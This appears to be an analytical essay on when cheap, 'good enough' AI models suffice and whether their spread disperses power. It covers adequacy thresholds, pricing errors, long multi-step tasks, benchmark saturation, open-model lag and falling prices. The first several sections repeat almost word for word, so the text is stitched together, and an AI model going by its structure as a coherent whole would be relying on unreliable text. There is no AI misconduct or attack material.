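# Where adequate AI is enough for influence, and where only the best will do

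## What does it mean for AI to be good enough?

Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy on the standard test in the early 2000s, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls further progress insignificant. A program from 2004 misread 42 of the test's 10,000 digits, and one of the best later programs misreads about 9. Few people who sort post or copy old forms would pay much for that improvement.

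Securities trading is different, because a trader's profit depends on what other traders do. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses nine weeks of message traffic from the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade, which show who lost each race as well as who won. For the 100 largest British shares, traders raced to trade at an out-of-date price about once a minute per share. The winner was most often ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth about £2, and six firms won 82% of the races. Across the world's stock markets, the sums at stake came to roughly $5 billion a year. These races depend on speed and hardly at all on judgement. Small advantages in prediction are profitable too. The paper quotes Robert Mercer, former co-head of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, who said that a firm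 can make billions by being right 50.75% of the time.

The difference affects who gains power as AI gets cheaper. An organisation that once stood out for being good at a task like digit reading loses that advantage when everybody can buy the software. In tasks like trading, the organisation with the best system can keep winning however good the cheap systems get. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, expect capability to be concentrated in some fields and widely available in others.

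### Adequacy and its limits

*Adequate AI* is AI that does a given task well enough that a better system would add less value than it costs. The *adequacy threshold* is the lowest quality at which AI is adequate for a given task and user. Azeem Azhar, who writes the technology newsletter Exponential View, points out in Fast Company Middle East's *The era of ‘good enough’ AI has arrived* that nobody needs the intelligence of a Nobel scientist to appeal a parking ticket. A model only needs to set out the facts and find the right rule.

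Whether a program is good enough depends on the user as much as the task. At the 2004 error rate, a program would get at least one digit wrong in about 2% of five-digit numbers, if errors are independent. Someone typing up old parish registers can accept that, but a bank reading cheques can't unless a second check catches the mistakes.

A *performance ceiling* is the level beyond which further improvement brings almost no practical benefit. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a voice-controlled device that accepts only a fixed set of commands. Once it recognises those, getting better at recognising rare words doesn't help its owner. Azhar compares this to an 8K television, which most viewers can barely tell from a 4K one.

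Airliners show the difference between the threshold and the ceiling. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, retells a story about Boeing, which in the 1960s treated the 747 as a secondary project and put its main effort into a supersonic airliner. Sixty years later, airliners still look much like the 747. Many passengers would like to cross the Atlantic in half the time, so speed is nowhere near its ceiling, but the extra speed costs more than they think it is worth. This matters for AI because thresholds move with prices. A better model that is too expensive this year may be worth buying next year if its price falls, whereas at a ceiling a better model brings no extra benefit.

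How would a buyer find the threshold in practice? Microsoft's *Your work might not need the smartest model* (2026) describes a small trial. It compared GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model from OpenAI, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and cheaper model from Anthropic, on three jobs of moving software to a newer version. On two of them the scores were within about a point of each other, and Astra cost 2.4 and 5.6 times as much. The remaining job, which moved a program from an old version of Java to a recent one, came out less neatly:

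| Java upgrade | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| With a written migration guide | 97%, $12.71 a run | 93%, $67.33 a run |
| Without the guide | 76%, $1.68 a run | 93%, $8.59 a run |

The cheaper model beat the more expensive one only when it had the guide, and with the guide it cost more per run than Astra did working alone. Each configuration was run only five times, and Microsoft warns that a one-point difference may not be reliable. The 17-point gap without the guide is harder to dismiss. Whether a model is adequate seems to depend on its instructions and tools as well as on the model itself.

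That may be part of why informed people disagree about how far cheap models will go. Raffel points to reports that small models, running on modest home computers inside well-built software, are nearly as useful for programming as the leading models of late 2025. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Fast Company Middle East that such models still fail at demanding programming work, even with that kind of software. He added that running a nearly free model six times to get one correct answer costs almost nothing in computing, but most people would rather pay $20 a month and get it right the first time. This seems right to me for ordinary users, because a price comparison should also count the time they spend checking answers.

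## What does it mean for AI to be good enough?

Computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy on the standard test since the early 2000s. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls further progress insignificant. A program from 2004 misread 42 of the test's 10,000 digits, and one of the best later programs misreads about 9. Few people who sort post or copy old forms would pay much for that improvement.

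In securities trading, by contrast, a trader's profit depends on what other traders do. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses nine weeks of message traffic from the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade, which show who lost each race as well as who won. For the 100 largest British shares, traders raced to trade at an out-of-date price about once a minute per share. The winner was most often ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth about £2, but the total at stake in the world's stock markets was roughly $5 billion a year. Six firms won 82% of the races. These races depend on speed and hardly at all on judgement. Small advantages in prediction are also profitable, though. The paper quotes Robert Mercer, former co-head of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying that a firm can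 make billions by being right 50.75% of the time.

The difference affects who gains power as AI gets cheaper. An organisation that stood out for doing a task like digit reading well loses that advantage when everybody can buy the software. In tasks like trading, however, the organisation with the best system can keep winning no matter how good the cheap systems get. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) expect a mixture, with capability concentrated in some fields and widely available in others.

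### Adequacy and its limits

*Adequate AI* is AI that does a given task well enough that a better system would add less value than it costs. The *adequacy threshold* is the level of quality at which AI becomes adequate for a given task and user. Azeem Azhar, who writes the technology newsletter Exponential View, says in Fast Company Middle East's *The era of ‘good enough’ AI has arrived* (2026) that nobody needs the intelligence of a Nobel scientist to appeal a parking ticket. A model that sets out the facts and finds the right rule is adequate for that task.

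Whether a program is good enough depends on the user as much as the task. At the 2004 error rate, a program would get at least one digit wrong in about 2% of five-digit numbers, if the errors are independent. That is adequate for someone typing up old parish registers, but not for a bank reading cheques, unless a second check catches the mistakes.

A *performance ceiling* is the level beyond which further improvement has almost no practical benefit. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a voice-controlled device that accepts only a fixed set of commands. Once it recognises those commands, understanding rare words better doesn't help its owner. Azhar compares this to an 8K television, which most viewers can barely tell from a 4K one.

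A threshold is the point where further improvement stops being worth its price, while a ceiling is the point where it stops bringing any benefit. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, retells a story about Boeing, which in the 1960s treated the 747 as a secondary project and focused on a supersonic airliner. Sixty years later, airliners still look much like the 747. Speed is nowhere near its ceiling, since plenty of passengers would like to cross the Atlantic in half the time, but the extra speed costs more than they think it is worth. Thresholds, unlike ceilings, move with prices, so a better AI model that is too expensive this year may be worth buying next year.

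How would a buyer find the threshold in practice? Microsoft's *Your work might not need the smartest model* (2026) describes a small trial. It compared GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model from OpenAI, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and cheaper model from Anthropic, on three jobs of moving software to a newer version. On two of them the scores were within about a point of each other, and Astra cost 2.4 and 5.6 times as much. The remaining job, which moved a program from an old version of Java to a recent one, came out less neatly:

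| Java upgrade | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| With a written migration guide | 97%, $12.71 a run | 93%, $67.33 a run |
| Without the guide | 76%, $1.68 a run | 93%, $8.59 a run |

The cheaper model beat the more expensive one only when it had the guide, and with the guide it cost more per run than Astra alone. Five runs per configuration is a small sample, and Microsoft warns that a one-point difference may not be reliable. The 17-point gap without the guide is harder to dismiss. Whether a model is adequate seems to depend on its instructions and tools as well as on the model itself.

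That may be part of why informed people disagree about how far cheap models will go. Raffel points to reports that small models, running on modest home computers inside well-built software, are nearly as useful for programming as the leading models of late 2025. Max Weinbach, an analyst at the firm Creative Strategies, told Fast Company Middle East that such models still break down on demanding programming work, even inside such software. He added that running a nearly free model six times to get one correct answer costs almost nothing in computing, but most people would rather pay $20 a month and get it right the first time. A buyer who counts the time spent checking answers may find that the free model was never adequate.

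### Who supplies the model, and who is on the other side

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, such as the best model currently available through the most expensive ChatGPT or Claude subscription. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can be downloaded and run by anyone with suitable hardware. Someone who has downloaded one to a laptop can keep using it offline, and its developer cannot take it back.

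A *commodity capability* is an AI ability that many suppliers offer at similar quality and low price. Translating a menu with a phone is an example, and few diners know whose model they are using. Companies increasingly treat AI as a commodity, and The Next Web (2026) describes their rule as choosing the cheapest model that meets their quality standard. An adequate ability is not a commodity if only one company sells it.

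A *contested task* is a task whose success depends on doing better than an opponent who adapts. Spam filtering is a familiar example, since spammers rewrite their messages until some get through. In chess, the value of a stronger program depends on the opponent. Fogelson and colleagues observe that any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion, so a player who only wants to beat humans gains nothing from a stronger program. A stronger program does help against another chess program.

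An adequate model isn't necessarily a weak one, and in late 2026 it may be as good as the best in the world was a year earlier. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI could reliably complete programming jobs that take a person about half an hour. As of December, the best models often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and models have settled conjectures that Paul Erdős left open. Raffel asks whether anyone needs that ability from a model when the request is for a taco recipe. Abilities are still uneven, so a model's success at one task is a poor guide to how it will do at the next.

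### The argument from cheap AI to shared power

The claim that adequate AI will spread influence has four steps, and each can fail.

1. Some influence comes from performing a task. This is false of influence that rests on office or ownership: a court's ruling binds people because a court issued it, however well a machine could have drafted it.
2. The task needs only a certain quality. Contested tasks break this step, because each improvement by an opponent raises the quality needed.
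3. That quality becomes cheap. It may stay expensive if the few developers who can reach it keep their models and methods to themselves.
4. So the influence spreads. It stays where it was if the task also needs a *complementary resource*, meaning something other than AI that turns AI output into results, such as data, an audience or legal authority.

The closest published argument is in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, where Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that models built on small, fixed budgets will approach the performance of the best models, because each further increase in spending improves performance less. They infer that access to powerful AI could become as common as owning a computer, which they think suggests "a likely dispersion of power to individuals".

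Nearly all of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues supports the third step, with equations and some market data. Falling training costs also give that step some support. According to Pilz and colleagues, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Gundlach and colleagues spend about a sentence on the move from access to power, which is the weakest part of the argument. They also make an exception for contests, where a tiny difference in ability can decide who wins, as in a running race. This exception could be large, since Pilz and colleagues count law and entertainment, alongside trading, among the fields where a slight lead over rivals can bring outsized rewards.

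Another worry about the second step doesn't involve opponents. Azhar, who otherwise favors cheap models, expects them to create new users with new habits, and those habits to create demand for things that only frontier models can do. A small firm that starts by having AI answer its email may soon want AI to run its accounts. Answering email stays cheap, but firms come to set themselves apart through harder tasks.

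### Influence over what, and spread to whom

"Influence" here covers economic gain, persuasion, and coercion or control. This division roughly follows the political scientist Joseph Nye, who in *What China and Russia Don't Get About Soft Power* (2013) defines power as the ability to affect others to get the outcomes one wants, and says that it works mainly through coercion, payment or attraction. Economic gain fits least well, since a profit gives its owner power over other people only when the owner can use it to influence them.

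The same software can have different results in each case. Suppose a model writes good letters in forty languages. A shop can use it to sell abroad, and the extra profit lasts until its competitors do the same, after which much of the benefit probably goes to customers through lower prices. A political campaign can use it to write to voters in their own languages, but it then competes with every other sender for the same few minutes of attention. A tax office can use it to send clearer demands to more people, who will pay because the office can fine them. The shop's advantage is the easiest to copy, and the tax office's is the hardest.

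"Spreads" is also ambiguous, and its ambiguity is more harmful. It can mean that more actors gain a power, which weakens the position of those who already held it. It can also mean that those who already hold the power use it more cheaply, and therefore more often and on more people, which strengthens their position.

*Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes how challengers to sitting members of Congress used AI in the 2024 American elections to produce personalised calls to voters, frequent blog posts and podcasts in the candidate's own voice, work that once took a well-funded campaign. It also describes a candidate for governor of Tokyo who used an AI avatar to answer more than 8,000 questions online. These cases show that outsiders can do more work than before, but not that they win more votes.

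On the other hand, Schneier and Sanders note that newly elected leaders have always struggled to impose their will on a large civil service. Where AI does the civil servants' work, a leader can change its instructions immediately. Ohio has used AI to revise its entire administrative code and delete millions of words of outdated or redundant text. Its leaders presented this as a way to improve efficiency, but a government with other aims could use the same method to remove protections it disliked.

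One product can have both effects at once. A translation model lets an exiled newspaper follow events in a dozen countries and lets the security ministry back home read the newspaper. Who benefits more may change over time. An earlier essay on Schneier's site, *The Quick vs. the Strong*, argues that dissidents, criminals and other outsiders take up new technology faster, while large institutions have more power for it to magnify once they catch up. Sanders likewise told Jacobsen, in *Rewiring Democracy*, that AI can benefit both the powerful and the relatively powerless, but that the powerful have many advantages in getting the most from it.

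Counting users can mislead. If a tool doubles everyone's reach, an activist who could reach 1,000 people now reaches 2,000, and a ministry that could reach a million now reaches two million. More people have a power that few had before, but the gap between the activist and the ministry has also doubled.

A low price also doesn't guarantee that people will use AI. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that more than half the population used AI in some countries, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. In countries where few people use AI, free software may reach government ministries well before it reaches most of the population.

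## How can one tell when better AI stops adding value?

A ministry that already reaches a million people gains from better AI only as long as the improvement does something more for it. Pilz and colleagues use a simple model to explain when that stops. In it, an AI system's performance depends on how much its developer spends on computing power for training and how efficiently that money turns into performance. This efficiency keeps rising. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Between 2012 and 2022, better methods halved, about every nine months, the computing power needed to recognise images with a given accuracy.

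This has an *access effect*, in which a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. It also has a *performance effect*, in which any given budget, large or small, buys better performance. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a mid-sized one and an individual. The large company is the first to build a model with some new ability. The mid-sized company follows, and eventually the individual does too, but by then the large company has a better model.

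A ceiling on useful performance blocks the performance effect but not the access effect. Suppose performance above 100 adds no value, and each year's progress halves a developer's distance from 100. A leader at 98 and a follower at 80 move to 99 and 90 after one year, and to 99.5 and 95 after two. Both close their distance to 100 at the same rate, but the gap between them falls from 18 points to 4.5.

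Some ceilings are technical: the model has extracted everything useful from its training data and can't get more accurate. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues, which suggested that most uses of AI were still far from that point. Practical ceilings, where accuracy still rises but nobody benefits, are probably more common. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a content filter, since a weak model may already catch most harmful phrases. That example is shaky, because people who want to get past a filter will reword their messages.

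Pilz and colleagues first model a case in which spending stays constant, everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and developers use only what they train themselves. They then relax all three assumptions. AI companies' spending on computing rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and the leading developers now publish less about their methods, which widens their lead. Open-weight models narrow it. But once performance reaches a practical ceiling, extra spending doesn't help the leader, who can keep customers only by other means, such as making it inconvenient to switch.

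### Putting a price on errors

Few tasks have a ceiling as clear as the one for reading digits. For the rest, a buyer can work out whether a better model is worth its price. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.01 a task and makes errors 3% of the time, while a better one costs $0.10 and makes errors 2% of the time. Over 100 tasks, the better model costs $9 more and prevents one error. It pays only if an error costs more than $9. In general:

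*break-even cost of an error = difference in price per task ÷ difference in error rate*

A better model that costs 9 cents more per answer and prevents one error in every 100 is worth buying only if the average error costs more than $9. A café whose chatbot gives the wrong opening hours may lose a sale and annoy a customer, but if the average loss is $9 or less, the cheap model is adequate. If a wrongly refused benefit costs the claimant $900 in missed rent and borrowing, the better model prevents $9 of expected loss per decision for the extra 9 cents.

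But the benefits office, which chooses the model, doesn't bear that loss. Suppose an appeal costs the office $200 and only one in 25 wrongly refused people appeals. Each wrongful refusal then costs the office $8 on average, so the cheap model is adequate for the office but not for the claimants.

This problem also affects published estimates. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) define the "price of error" as what the organisation using the model would pay to avoid one mistake. For medical diagnosis, they take a typical malpractice payout of $500,000 and calculate that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a claim, which gives $333 per error. This figure excludes harm to patients who never sue.

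Zellinger and Thomson also used hard mathematics problems to compare models that reason at length before answering with models that don't. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question, but they were worth it once an error cost more than about 20 cents (elsewhere in the paper the figure is one cent). Redoing a five-minute task costs more than 20 cents at any wage above $2.40 an hour. When the researchers also priced waiting time at $5 a minute, the break-even cost of an error rose to about $10. They conclude that organisations automating meaningful work should usually buy the most powerful model available.

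The models they tested are now old, but the reasoning holds wherever computing is cheap compared with wages. It doesn't carry over to easy tasks, because it depends on the large gap between the models' error rates on hard problems. When two models make almost the same number of errors, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the break-even cost grows without limit, which is how a ceiling appears in this calculation.

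More recent models fall in between. *Artificial Effort* (2026) compares the cost of AI with what people earn in online experiments. The two best models it tested got 82.5% right for under 25 cents a task, and a cheaper one got 78% right for 3 cents. If those costs cover a single attempt, the better models are worth the extra money once an error costs more than about $4.90. If they cover all 20 attempts at each task, that threshold drops to about 24 cents.

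A buyer can also combine two models, with the cheap one answering first and passing on questions when its confidence is low. Zellinger and Thomson found that this was usually worse than using the strong model alone once an error cost more than 10 cents. The exception was a cheap model that answered poorly but was unusually good at flagging its own wrong answers. The pair then beat the strong model alone in most of the cases tested, even when an error cost $10,000. A model's error rate is therefore not enough to tell whether it is adequate, because errors it flags cost much less than errors nobody notices.

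### Long tasks need better models

Many jobs consist of steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, then *n* steps all succeed with probability *p* to the power *n*:

| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Someone who is happy with a 95% chance of success on a single step needs about 99.7% per step to have the same chance over 20 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of steps a task can have before the chance of success falls to *s* as ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*), where *p* is the chance of success on each step. For even odds, that is about 14 steps at 95% reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as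 long feasible.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) applies the same arithmetic to human workers. The theory is named after the part, one of thousands, whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its model, the value of a product depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. A quality of 0.95 can mean a task has a 5% chance of ruining the product, or that it always leaves the product with 95% of its value. The second reading matters for AI because a model that never fails outright but loses 5% of the value at each step also ends up with 36% of it after 20 steps.

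Kremer's model implies that improving one step of a job is worth more when the other steps are more reliable. If one step of a 20-step job improves from 95% to 99% reliability, the whole job succeeds about 4 percentage points more often when the other 19 steps are each 99.9% reliable, but only 1.5 points more often when they are each 95% reliable. An organisation that does everything else well therefore has reason to keep paying for better AI after a less reliable rival has stopped.

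Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. This is only partly true of AI, because a cheap model can be run again when it fails. If a check catches every failure and each step gets one retry, a model that succeeds 95% of the time per step reaches 99.75% per step and about 95% over 20 steps. This requires the two attempts to fail independently, and Zellinger and Thomson warn that repeating a question to the same model often doesn't produce a correct answer.

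The basic formula can also give too high an estimate, because reliability may fall as a job goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numbers attached and had them keep a running total as new words came in. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them had less than a 50% chance of getting 15 steps in a row right. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more mistakes in later steps. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go.

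Better AI can also add value by reducing how much people need to check. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who can have AI fetch data, analyse it and draft a report. Checking the report takes the same effort however many of the earlier steps AI did, so handing over all three steps can save the checks on the first two. If each step is 80% reliable, all three succeed about half the time, and the data scientist will probably want to check each one. At 95%, all three succeed 86% of the time, and checking only the report may be enough.

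In this model, better AI can bring little benefit for a while and then suddenly change how a firm works. A buyer who got nothing from the last upgrade might have no more to gain, or might be just short of handing over the whole job. Demirer and colleagues find that the steps people give to AI tend to be adjacent, which fits their theory but doesn't show that these sudden changes happen.

### A saturated benchmark is weak evidence

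People often judge whether AI has mastered a task by benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score about the same, near the highest score anyone has achieved. Saturation doesn't necessarily mean that AI has mastered the task or that the cheapest of those models will do.

The benefits example shows why this can be wrong. One model is right 97% of the time and the other 98%. On a 500-question test, a one-point gap is well within the range of chance, and it would take about 1,900 questions to tell the models apart by the usual statistical standard. The test would show a tie, even though the better model would save claimants $9 per decision.

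Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks for language models. For each, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap expected from chance, and turned the result into an index from 0 to 1. Twenty-nine benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or more, which they call high or very high saturation. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. There was no clear difference in saturation between benchmarks that kept their questions secret and those that didn't, though only four of the 60 kept them secret.

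The count of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues adjust for benchmark size. To stop a few huge tests from dominating, they treat a benchmark with 10,000 questions as if it had 100, which makes models more likely to look tied. When they used the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% remained in the same saturation band (out of five).

The index also uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the highest possible score. A benchmark can therefore have a high index when all the top models do badly, because they are stuck at the same level. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that saturation often means a benchmark can no longer separate models, not that the models have mastered the task. Saturation can mean mastery if the test is good and the scores are near its true maximum, as with recognizing handwritten digits.

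Models with equal scores can also differ in ability. Researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested this in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). They picked questions that three leading models from the previous half-year had all answered correctly, and kept only newer models' correct answers to them, so that scores could no longer separate the models. An AI judge compared the full records of how pairs of models had reached their answers. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how the models would do on harder questions, and their error was about a fifth of what they got by assuming that every new model was as good as the average older one.

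The method isn't dependable yet. In mathematics and science it did no better than that crude assumption in four of ten trials, and judges from late 2024 underrated the first reasoning models. The differences it finds also don't matter to users who ask only easy questions, because every model answers those correctly.

The opposite mistake is to treat a benchmark that still separates models as evidence that people need the better one. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) points out that a question separates the best models only if it is close to the limit of what they can do. Benchmark designers therefore keep writing harder questions, whether or not any customer needs them answered. A buyer would learn more from trying the models on a sample of its own past cases and estimating the cost of each mistake.

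### Does "good enough" last?

The analysis so far treats the threshold as fixed at a given price. The main objection is that the threshold moves because better AI creates new uses and raises expectations, so a model that was adequate last year may not be next year.

The best evidence on when better AI stops adding value comes from what businesses buy. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2026), Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach hundreds of models. Firms upgrade to more capable models as prices fall, according to a passage from their article quoted in the German newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. The median model in use, weighted by the amount of text processed, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on the study's intelligence scale during 2025. In a 2025 talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Fradkin reported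 that the average price people paid had stayed fairly flat, even though the price for a given level of intelligence had fallen. Buyers therefore seem to have spent much of the saving on better models.

Kremer's theory also gives a reason to expect this. In it, better workers take on products with more steps, and better AI should do the same. Customers may also come to expect more on old tasks. Someone who has used a chatbot that can find a lost parcel may have little patience with one that recites the returns policy. Martin Alderson, in *Winners and losers in the coming AI margin collapse (part 2)*, thinks cheap models have become good enough for many jobs that AI carries out on its own, but he also thinks it highly likely that new frontier models will soon make today's look antique.

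Old tasks, though, mostly don't get harder. Raffel recounts how the programmer Simon Willison asked Fable, Anthropic's flagship model, to fix a small display bug. Fable built a system for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done better.

Usage data also give this side some support. In *State of AI* (2025), Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues at OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z studied 100 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) passing through OpenRouter's marketplace. They suggest that translation, which was cheap and used relatively little, may be "solved", with good-enough models easy to find. They also found that some users stay with the first model that solves their problem. About 40% of those who took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were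 still using it in the fifth month, a far higher share than among people who started later.

That 40% is less reassuring than it looks, because five months is a short time, most users had left by the end of it, and some who stayed may have done so because switching is a nuisance. The models that kept their users were also at or near the frontier when they were released. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models that were only good enough when they entered the market retained almost no users, presumably because users could easily find another just as good.

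The two sides are less opposed than they seem. Suppose a firm uses a cheap model for email and then starts using an expensive one to write software, which takes far more text. The median model it uses, weighted by text, becomes much more capable, but its email needs no better a model than before. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found a similar pattern across the market. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, people moved to it from the previous Claude, but when the cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash came out, its use grew quickly without any visible loss to its rivals. The paper also found that the same app often uses several models. This suggests that much of the rise in the quality of the models people use comes from new work, and that a model can stay adequate for an old, uncontested task for years. The evidence is thin, though, because none of these studies follows a single task over time.

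Studies of how buyers respond to prices don't settle the question either, because their estimates don't show what people would pay for extra quality on a task they already do. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But they compared different models, and the expensive ones tend to be better, which hides some of the effect of price. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the *Emerging Market* study, estimated that a 10% price cut brings slightly more than 10% more use in the short run.

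A researcher would need to follow the same users on the same task as better models come out, and vary prices at random to measure how much extra they would pay for the better model. If people who translate emails would pay almost nothing extra this year, and still almost nothing after two more generations of models, then adequate AI has remained good enough for that task. If the amount starts near zero and climbs, users' expectations have risen. It would also help to know whether users accept the output, correct it or start again. Alderson notes that companies making AI coding tools already see which edits programmers accept and reject. One can't learn this from OpenRouter's data, since Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to the text itself, and the marketplace doesn't cover people who use ChatGPT directly.

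## How quickly does a capability become cheap and widely available?

A cheap model can stay adequate for an old task for years, but someone has to build it first. The *lag* is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of capability and a cheaper or open-weight model matching it. For open-weight models, the lag averaged about four months between January and May 2026, according to the research institute Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index.

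For each day in that period, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and looked for the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. The lag is the time since that date. The test is lenient, because Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of its benchmark scores and counted an open model as level if it scored higher at least 5% of the time. When an open model had to score higher outright, the average lag was six months.

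Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which came out five months before Kimi K2.6, in November. The average gap of 8 points suggests an even longer wait, since it is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

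In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag since January 2023 at about three months. The increase to four months may not be real, because the margin of error on the earlier figure ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months and Epoch has since changed its method. The lag also varies a lot. It briefly disappeared in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B matched the score of the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

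Most people can't run the largest open models at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single top-end gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Such a card can hold about 40 billion parameters in compressed form. The lag was a little over seven months on two sets of exam-style questions and about twelve on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. Epoch also assumed fairly short texts. Reasoning for 20,000 tokens before answering takes more memory, which leaves less room on the card for the model.

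### Why the real lag may be longer

Benchmark tuning affects the larger open models too. Epoch says they tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on the public ones. A buyer who relies on public scores may think an open model has caught up when it hasn't.

Epoch's figure also leaves out models that nobody outside a company can use. Leading developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. This makes no difference to a translator, who can't use an unreleased model anyway. But it matters a great deal to a rival if the developer uses the model for its own research or trading, because the rival falls behind as soon as the model works, even if it isn't yet on sale.

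The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. At that pace, a follower four months behind trails by nearly twice as much capability as before. If a task needs only a fixed level of capability, the follower still reaches that level, and sooner than it would have at the old pace, but in a contested task it faces a stronger opponent.

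### How fast prices fall

An open model that matches last year's best may still be expensive to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculates what it cost to run models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplies the tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token, because a model that reasons at length can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. The price of reaching a given score on science and mathematics questions fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The central estimate for software tasks was similar, but it was based on too few models to be sure that the price fell at all.

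How quickly prices fell depended heavily on the level of performance. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A task that costs $1 today would cost about 3 cents in a year at the first rate and 59 cents at the second.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest two technical reasons why better performance gets cheaper faster, but don't test them. Developers may make more use of *distillation*, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs, or of designs that use only part of the model for each piece of text. Competition probably helps too, since closed models in one middle band suddenly became cheaper while open ones did not. The starting point may matter most. The first model to reach a new level is often large and inefficient, which leaves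 a lot of room for savings, while models at the bottom were small and cheap to begin with. Hardware alone gets about 30% cheaper a year, a factor of 1.4, which accounts for most of the 1.7.

The slow fall in price for the least demanding tasks is not much of an obstacle, because those tasks already cost little. Cost is more of an obstacle for tasks that always need the best model. The cost of running whichever model was best at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as each improvement required larger models and longer reasoning. Users who only need last year's best get a large discount, but Gundlach and colleagues think the rising cost could restrict the best models to users with large budgets.

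### Does the leader's advantage shrink?

These are measurements of the recent past. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, which supplied the closest published argument that cheap AI will spread power, also gives a reason to expect followers to keep catching up. In it, Gundlach and colleagues measure a model by its *loss*, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text. They take this formula from earlier research, where *C* is the number of calculations used in training:

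*loss = 1.7 + 1,070 ÷ C^0.155*

No amount of computing gets the loss below 1.7. Ten times as much computing removes about 30% of whatever loss remains above that floor.

Now suppose that a leader and a follower both start with $1,000 to spend on training. Each year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as many calculations per dollar, and better methods make each calculation 2.8 times as effective. The follower's budget stays at $1,000, while the leader's grows 3.57-fold a year. At first the leader pulls ahead. But both are approaching the same floor, so the gap must eventually close. It is widest after

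*ln[ln(1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57) ÷ ln(1.4 × 2.8)] ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years*

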